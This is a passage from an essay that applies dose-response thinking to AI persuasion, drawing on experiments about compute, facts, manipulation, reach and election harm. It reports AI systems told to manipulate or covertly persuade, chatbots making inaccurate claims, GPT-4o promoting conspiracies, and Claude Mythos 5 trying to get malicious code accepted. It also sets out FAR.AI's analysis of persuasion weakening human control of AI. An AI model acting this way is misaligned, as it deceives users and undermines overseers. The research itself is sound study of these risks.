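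Persuasion may keep rising despite diminishing returns, because developers often multiply their compute from one generation of models to the next. By this formula, every doubling of compute adds about half a point. The developer in the opening example could have raised its model's effect from 5 points to 5.5 by doubling its compute, and could get the same increase by doubling it again.

The trend is much less certain for the models most people use. It was clearest among open models that the researchers had given identical training in conversation, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. Among models that developers had tuned with their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. A compute threshold would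 have missed this gain, which by the formula would take about 160 times as much compute.

The data also show no model size below which persuasion disappears. An open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, still shifted people's views by about 6 points. But compute measures what the developer put into a model, not the dose of persuasion that people receive. A toxicologist's dose-response curve would also need to show how much harm follows from each point of persuasion, and these experiments did not measure harm.

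### Training, instructions and facts

Several changes that leave a model's size alone had effects as large as a tenfold increase in compute, or larger.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tenfold more training compute | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, developers' own models | 0.6 |
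| Further training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

For the third method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a developer publishes a model's weights, tests of the original model may therefore understate how persuasive other people can make it.

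Personalisation had little effect, despite widespread concern about it. The number of facts mattered more, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values.

Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers' automated checks rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was only 62% when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

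The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Still, persuasiveness and inaccuracy tend to go together, which matters when judging harm. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

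### Adverts, debaters and canvassers

A score of 10 points is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign adverts in two experiments on 19,145 people. Its results are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the persuader's side, not points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale.

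Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video advert raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advert, which the researchers adjusted from an earlier experiment. The adverts lasted a minute at most, whereas chatbots typically wrote about 600 words in reply to the user, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

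In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but Claude models came first and Grok last in both experiments. General ability is evidently a poor guide to persuasiveness, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive even though it had recently scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult academic exam.

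These experiments also complicate the finding about facts, because the instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. A developer that tested GPT-5 with only that instruction would have measured about half the effect the model could produce. A capability threshold therefore needs a rule about how hard testers must try to make the model persuasive.

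Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, pitting newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against debaters and canvassers with strong incentives to win. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

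| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, after the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI average.

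The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. So a developer could make a chatbot considerably less persuasive without changing the model, by slowing it down and shortening its replies.

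The canvassers normally meet people face to face, so persuading them in text was unfamiliar, and nobody has run the same contest in speech. In text, models are well past OpenAI's old medium level, which was the persuasiveness of a randomly chosen person, but beating a debating champion doesn't make a model a country-wide change agent.

### From opinions to actions

People may change their opinions without changing their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour by asking British participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave more money to the organisations behind the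 petitions.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.05). In the second study, talking about the facts of the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

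The evidence that effects on opinions and signatures are unrelated is weak, because with only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The two effects may also differ because opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot can get supporters to act without changing their minds, and the percentage-point effect on opinion would not capture this.

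AI also outperformed human canvassers in a fundraising experiment. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years collecting for that charity. Because the sums were small, the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade people to hand over their savings.

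### Manipulative tactics

The experiments above measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google used this work in assessing whether the model had reached the company's critical capability level for manipulation.

Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A third group read information cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

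| Subject | Where the AI did better than the cards | Did telling it to manipulate add to the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, getting people to commit money | Only for strengthening beliefs |
| Public policy | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, getting people to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Health supplements | Reversing beliefs, when told to manipulate | Yes, for reversing beliefs |

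On health, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The researchers suggest that its safety training made it repetitive on medical topics, and the health cards were also unusually persuasive. Testing a model on one topic could therefore give the wrong impression of how it would do on another.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were more likely to take the actions offered, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine participants from different conditions, so some of the gap may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus in the first place.

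The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3% of replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but outcomes did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations don't establish causation, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

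On policy topics, the instruction to manipulate increased process harm but did not measurably change outcomes. A single manipulation score could not show both results. Two levels of manipulation are also too few to show the shape of a dose-response curve.

### A curve that bends back

One experiment varied an AI's behaviour by degrees, but the behaviour was friendliness, not persuasion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal calculations. The five settings ran from −1, where the model was cold and formal, through 0, where it behaved normally, to +1, where it was very warm and claimed to have feelings.

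In the main trial, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. People found the model most engaging and likeable at +0.5, and less so at +1, the most intense version, which seems to have put them off. Their attachment to the model and their wish for future AI companionship followed the same pattern.

Belief that AI systems really are conscious, by contrast, rose roughly linearly as the models were made friendlier, and was about 5 points higher on average for the friendly versions than for the cold ones. The dose-response curve can therefore be a straight line for one effect and a hump for another, so a regulator would have to decide which effect matters before asking what shape the curve has.

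Toxicologists usually include a very high dose because they expect the greatest harm there. Here, because of the hump, comparing only −1 with +1 would have missed the setting with the strongest effect on attachment. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to +0.28, on the rising side of the hump, so slightly friendlier models would probably increase attachment.

If persuasion follows a similar curve, an extremely pushy chatbot might persuade fewer people than a moderately pushy one. But that wouldn't make low doses safe, because the attachment curve was already rising at ordinary levels of friendliness.

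### How long a change of mind lasts

The impact of repeated conversations depends partly on how much of the first one's effect remains when the second begins. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell to about 15% of its original size, from 12.9 points to 1.9, after five to ten months. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

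Radiation protection tracks cumulative doses because past exposure can still cause cancer many years later. The effects of persuasion seem less lasting. Suppose people have one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. The total just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at about 16.7. The ten-month results suggest that the effect fades more slowly as time passes, so the real ceiling would be higher.

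This calculation also assumes that a tenth conversation works as well as the first. People could instead grow tired of the arguments, or start to trust the chatbot more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most studies have used a single exposure, often one written message, and calls for longer experiments.

### Longer and repeated conversations

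There is some evidence on how the length of a single conversation affects persuasion. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants reported after each of five turns how far they accepted the argument. Acceptance rose at first and then tended to level off. In the debaters' contest, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so later claims also added less than early ones.

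These results suggest that the effect grows fastest in the first few turns, as risk does at low doses in the supra-linear model of radiation risk. If so, cutting a conversation from ten turns to five would prevent less than half of the effect. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to conversations of different lengths. People who keep talking may differ from those who stop, and people who report their opinion after every turn may feel pressure to be consistent.

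There is less evidence on how the number of conversations affects persuasion. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, who rated afterwards how much their opinions had changed. The data may show whether later conversations feel less persuasive. But everyone in the final data had all four conversations, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are included, so the data can't show what fewer conversations would have done.

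Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test, an eight-week field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

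Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical vote, these were shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade people. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received at least one such argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

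Even at this low dose, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although their actual use didn't fall significantly. A company that pushed harder might therefore make its chatbot more persuasive but find that people use it less.

Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship. They divided people into thirds by how many opportunities their earlier conversations had offered to raise the subject. The top third went on to receive an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This result does not prove that extra conversations add nothing.

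A rough calculation suggests that the experiment was too small to detect an effect proportional to the number of conversations. Such an effect would have moved the top third about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third. Judging by the study's overall precision, the margin of error on that difference would be around ±0.09. The researchers would have needed roughly twenty times as many participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

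### How many people a chatbot reaches

No experiment has measured how total opinion change grows with the number of people reached. Multiplying potency by the number of conversations assumes that the two grow in proportion. This could underestimate the total, since people who change their minds may persuade their friends, or overestimate it, since a very large campaign may provoke a backlash or a rival campaign.

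Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data for a week in September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% were requests for a recommendation on how to vote. These small shares still amount to many conversations because the total is very large, but the people who raise politics may be the ones whose views are hardest to change.

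The field experiment shows how much exposure can matter. If a chatbot has a million users and hidden persuasion shifts their vote by 1 percentage point, it changes 10,000 votes. Open conversations that shift the vote by 21 points would need to reach only about 48,000 users, fewer than one in twenty, to change as many. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

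So researchers have measured a curve for only part of what "dose" can mean.

| Kind of dose | What the experiments varied | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training compute, over more than four powers of ten | Rises with the logarithm of compute, but not reliably for developers' own tuned models |
| Length of a conversation | Turns and claims, without random assignment to different lengths | Probably steep at first, then flatter |
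| Number of conversations | One or many, with little in between | Unknown |
| People reached | Nothing | Unknown |

### The smallest effect an experiment can find

Even a much better set of experiments would leave the low end of the curve blank. The number of people needed depends on how much opinions vary and how small an effect the researchers want to find. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

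people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the effect is real. With a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula reduces to 9,800 divided by the square of the effect.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
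|---|---|
| 5 points | about 390 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 |

The third row is the opening example. To show that a model with an effect of 5.5 points is more persuasive than one with an effect of 5, a developer would need 39,200 people for each model, or 78,400 in total. That is slightly more than took part in the three *Science* experiments combined. The developer would also have to repeat the test for every release.

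Researchers can reduce the required sample sizes by asking for people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them, since most of the variation between people exists before the conversation. The field experiment's margin of error implies that such adjustments cut the required sample by about four-fifths. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points would then take about 8,000 people per group, which a large developer could afford. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would still take about 200,000 per group, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, as in radiation research.

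Finding no significant effect therefore doesn't establish that there is a threshold. In the follow-up to the debaters' contest, the human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9, so it could have been zero or as large as the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points. In the friendliness experiment, a single session had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later, while four weeks of sessions raised it by about 5 points. This could mean there is a threshold somewhere between one session and twenty, or that every session added the same amount. In the second case, one session would add only a quarter of a point, far too little to detect in a group of about 1,500 people.

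The same average can also result from very different patterns. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.1 points, or that one person in 200 moved by 20 points and nobody else moved.

A careful experiment that finds no effect can still set an upper limit on the effect's size. If the estimate is zero with a margin of error of 0.5 points, one conversation probably moves the average person by less than half a point. Whether that is small enough depends on how many people use the model. A shift of 0.1 points, too small for this experiment to detect, would total 10 million person-points across 100 million people. Model B in the opening example produced the same total with an effect of 10 points and a million conversations.

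## How changed opinions turn into serious harm

Someone whose agreement with a statement rises from 50 to 55 has not yet been harmed, and may just be better informed. Harm comes later, if the new opinion leads the person to skip a treatment, lose their savings or help elect a bad candidate. So even if persuasion has no threshold below which it has no effect, a later step towards harm might have one, and small changes of opinion might then never cause harm.

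### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's judgement. It occurs even if the manipulation leads to no further harm. By definition, no amount of it is safe, and the total grows with each manipulative message. Other considerations can still outweigh it, as when a man lies to stop a drunk friend from driving.

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend concentrating on process harm, partly because people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad. Outcomes also depend on the user. A chatbot that persuades its users to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer can check a chatbot's replies for guilt trips before release but can't check how those replies will affect each user.

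Process harm is a poor guide to severity, though, because there is no accepted way to compare a million mild appeals to guilt, each a small wrong, with one death. The concept also leaves out much of the persuasion in the experiments, since a chatbot that changes votes with accurate arguments may not bypass anyone's reasoning.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or behaviour and the change is against the person's interests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what can follow when someone uses AI to manipulate an election. The initial harm is that voters hold false beliefs they would not otherwise hold. The eventual impact is a result that differs from what voters really wanted, and perhaps a loss of trust in elections.

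Changed opinions must pass two obvious all-or-nothing steps to change an election result. Voters must switch candidate, and enough of them must switch to change the winner. The first step doesn't protect a large electorate from small amounts of persuasion, because some voters are always close to switching, just as some people are always close to falling ill. The second may protect more, because most elections are not close enough for a few thousand votes to change the winner.

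### An election as a step

In an invented election between A and B, nobody knows beforehand who will win. The margin is equally likely to lie anywhere from 200,000 votes in A's favour to 200,000 in B's. A chatbot then persuades 5,000 of A's voters to switch to B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin moves by 10,000. The result changes only if A would otherwise have won by less than that:

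chance of a changed result = 10,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5%

| Voters who switch | Movement in the margin | Chance of a changed result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.0025% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1.25% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |

Halving the number of voters persuaded halves the chance of changing the result, even when only a handful are persuaded. The result flips all at once when enough voters switch, but the expected harm (the chance of a changed result multiplied by the harm it would do) rises in proportion to the number of switches. Uncertainty about the margin has the same effect here as differences between people's thresholds have in toxicology. The expected harm stops rising only after 100,000 switches, when B is certain to win.

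Past elections would give a misleading impression of safety. If each election has a 2.5% chance of a changed result, there is a 60% chance that 20 such elections would pass without one. A changed result would also be hard to prove, because five thousand people who changed their minds in private conversations would leave very little evidence. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, but they recommend doing so only in extreme cases with robust evidence of manipulation.

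The field experiment's estimate for hidden persuasion implied 10,000 changed votes per million users. If all those voters switched from A to B in the invented election, there would be a 5% chance of a different winner. The true effect could easily be zero, but Velez and colleagues say that effects this small could matter in a close election.

A changed result isn't necessarily harmful, since B might be the better candidate. Counting the 2.5% as a chance of harm assumes either that B is worse or that it is bad for this kind of persuasion to decide an election, whoever wins. The second assumption is plausible for hidden manipulation but much less plausible for a chatbot that gave voters good reasons to switch.

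### When the straight line fails

If candidate A is certain to lead by at least 150,000 votes, a chatbot that switches fewer than 75,000 voters can't change the winner, so 75,000 switches is a true effect threshold. But forecasts are rarely that certain. If A's forecast lead is normally distributed with a mean of 100,000 votes and a standard deviation of 50,000, then 5,000 switches have a 1.3% chance of changing the result and 2,500 have a 0.6% chance. The risk is still nearly proportional to the number of switches. If the mean is 200,000 instead, the chance from 5,000 switches falls to about 1 in 25,000, which is reasonable to ignore but isn't zero. People who want to change a result will also look for close races, so the risk in an average election is a poor guide to the risk in the ones they target.

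The line can also fail when campaigns cancel out. If B's supporters use a chatbot to win 5,000 voters and A's supporters use one to win 5,000 back, the margin doesn't move. Doubling the potency of both chatbots wouldn't change that. A hundred independent campaigns, each as likely to help one side as the other, would typically produce a net shift about as large as ten campaigns all pushing the same way. The total effect then grows more slowly than the amount of persuasion, so the first few campaigns matter most. The effects of hidden instructions in one popular chatbot would not cancel out, because every conversation would push in the same direction. Cancelling also doesn't remove process harm, because voters manipulated by both sides are harmed twice.

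Some harms happen only when enough people act. Suppose a bank can survive 10,000 customers withdrawing their savings on the same day, and 1,000 do so on an ordinary day. A chatbot that frightens another 2,000 into withdrawing won't bring the bank down. A regulator who knew those figures could treat 9,000 extra withdrawals as an effect threshold. But if the bank's breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 11,000 withdrawals, 1,000 extra withdrawals have a 10% chance of causing a collapse, and 2,000 have a 20% chance. The risk then rises in proportion to the number of extra withdrawals, with no level below which it is zero.

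Other harms have no collective step. If a chatbot persuades people to stop taking their medicine, the damage adds up patient by patient. Trust in institutions may also wear away gradually. The researcher Felix Simon argues in a Transformer opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that AI is unlikely to shift election results much in the near future and that the steady erosion of trust is the bigger danger. Bernardi and colleagues describe one way trust could erode. Once people believe they can't tell AI-made material from the real thing, politicians can dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. This could happen even if AI persuaded hardly anyone.

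### A few people with important decisions

Not every route to severe harm passes through millions of people. An official who approves a dangerous policy, or an engineer who accepts unsafe code, can do great damage with one decision. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, by Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) of the research group FAR.AI, examines decisions that could weaken human control over AI systems. It uses this formula:

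risk = hazard frequency × probability of harm × impact

The hazard frequency is how often people face decisions of a given kind. The probability of harm is the chance that they decide badly, and the impact is the damage that follows. Suppose such decisions arise 100 times a year and people get 1% of them wrong. If a manipulative AI raises the error rate to 3%, it causes two more bad decisions a year. Another hundred million ordinary users would not change this figure, because they don't face these decisions.

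Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to assess five invented situations inside AI companies. The median respondent rated four of the five realistic or very realistic. On average, respondents estimated that persuasion by an AI secretly pursuing its own goals would raise the chance of a bad decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. But estimates for one situation ranged from under 5 points to over 30, and nearly every situation received every rank from most to least risky.

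Some of the eight researchers may have been answering different questions. The one who gave the lowest estimate for that situation expected automatic monitoring to catch the problem, while one who gave one of the highest expected people to trust an assistant that had been reliable before. Only a few of the eight had studied AI persuasion, and most already ranked it among their main concerns about misaligned AI, so the averages are weak evidence of the true risk.

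In at least one real incident, during a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. According to Levy and colleagues, the attempt failed because of human vigilance. They also suggest that bad arguments can make a reviewer more suspicious.

Organisations can change how this risk rises with persuasive power by requiring two people to approve a decision. If a misleading argument has a one in ten chance of persuading each reviewer, and they decide independently, it gets past both one time in a hundred. Halving the chance of persuading each reviewer cuts the risk to a quarter, so the risk curve flattens at low doses. The protection is weaker if the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

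A capability threshold suits this kind of harm better than it suits mass persuasion, because the harm depends on how well a model can persuade one well-placed person. The usual experiments don't measure that, since they test paid volunteers discussing subjects such as a tax. An engineer reviewing code may be harder to persuade than those volunteers, or may defer to the AI out of habit. Levy and colleagues propose giving people a decision too hard to check unaided, then comparing those who get help from an honest AI with those whose AI argues for the wrong answer.

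### Getting people to listen

A campaign that wants to persuade voters with a chatbot must first get them to talk to it. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of doing this in early 2025. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and priced conversations with people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. In their experiments, one conversation still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later, so they assumed that 20 conversations would win one vote.

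| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised without a reward | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's experimental effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was about 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. If 14% of both effects survived, adverts would cost about $7 per vote and chatbots between $340 and $530. However, these estimates are for older chatbots. On the immigration question that both studies used, the chatbots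 that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in 2026 had an immediate effect of 20 points, compared with 13 for the older ones. That would cut the cost per vote by about a third if the effect faded at the same rate.

Finding enough people willing to talk to the chatbot was harder than paying for them. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert with the reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. If advertising prices didn't rise, this would cost about $4 million. Many campaigns could afford that, but spending more wouldn't get the other 99% to take part.

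The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If that holds for chatbots, a capability threshold limits persuasiveness, which varies less than exposure.

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach people, but it still needs the right subject to come up. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Velez and colleagues tried to bring up basic income more subtly and had few openings, although they had chosen it because it connects to everyday worries about money and work. They estimate that without the economic news and suggested topics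 they added, reaching 60% of the group would have taken another 11 weeks. Other subjects would have been even harder to bring up subtly, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

Slanted answers changed opinions more when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and gave some of them a version instructed to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later.

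People also raise politics with chatbots on their own, though not often. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, they do so about as often as they ask about home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. But politics' share of conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, so exposure seems to increase just before people vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two places in a primary for mayor. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat.

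Some AI persuasion may also replace persuasion that would have happened anyway. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate might otherwise have watched a campaign advert or talked to a relative with strong opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a gap in the research, because the net effect on society depends on what the conversation replaced.

### Audiences that adapt

People resist persuasion when they recognise it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to persuade them. Knowing only that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to help them resist. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

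Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who already trusted scientific authority became more likely to support climate measures, while those who distrusted it found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support such measures. The same dose had opposite effects on the two groups, which an average across all participants could have hidden.

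None of this creates an effect threshold, and resistance may be weakest at low doses. People who had Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people who had a neutral one. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised that rating by only 0.13 standard deviations. Critics of the linear no-threshold model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage better than large amounts. Resistance to persuasion seems to follow the opposite pattern, since people notice heavy-handed attempts and mostly miss gentle ones. Even so, noticing gave little protection, since the open conversation still changed far more minds.

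Independent auditors can notice hidden persuasion that individual users miss, because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watch for a political slant.

### Persuasion that helps

The best-known benefit comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. In the first of two main studies, 27% of those who had the conversation ended up doubting their theory, compared with 2% of a control group who discussed something else. The effect had not measurably faded two months later, although most of the political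 effects in other experiments had faded within one month.

Later work supports the finding. According to a review that Velez and colleagues cite, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on theories that were only days old, with 789 Americans after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

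Language models can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had about the same effect, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them.

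After the experiment, the researchers revealed the deception and had an AI correct the false claims. People then believed the theory less than they had at the start, so the damage can be repaired, but few people outside an experiment get a prompt correction from the source that misled them. The researchers also found that instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Such a rule can mostly spare helpful conversations, which a limit on persuasive ability would weaken as much as harmful ones.

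Chatbots can help in ordinary politics too. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side with an AI that presented opposing views softened their positions by 0.43 standard deviations, and their opinion of their opponents improved by 0.33, compared with people who wrote an essay without AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that British users learned as much about political topics from chatbots as from looking things up themselves.

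### Where the comparison with radiation and chemicals breaks down

Regulators can add an X-ray dose to a neutron dose in sieverts, which account for how harmful each type of radiation is, but persuasion has no comparable unit. Velez and colleagues reported the effect of their open conversation in standard deviations, in points on a five-point scale and as a shift in a hypothetical vote, and none of these measures how much harm it did. A total of ten person-points means very little if five are movement on vaccination and five are movement on a local bypass.

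It is also unclear whether doses of persuasion add up over time. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. But it concluded that detecting the build-up from several doses of partisan media would require an experiment with an unrealistic number of people. Radiation researchers have the same problem with sample size, but they can follow workers with recorded doses for decades, whereas there is no comparable record of the arguments people encounter.

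People can respond to attempted persuasion by asking for evidence, consulting a friend or closing the chat window, and they can learn to do so more often. Cells also respond to radiation, but their response doesn't depend on the reputation of the radiation's source. A persuasion curve measured this year may therefore be wrong next year, even for the same model.

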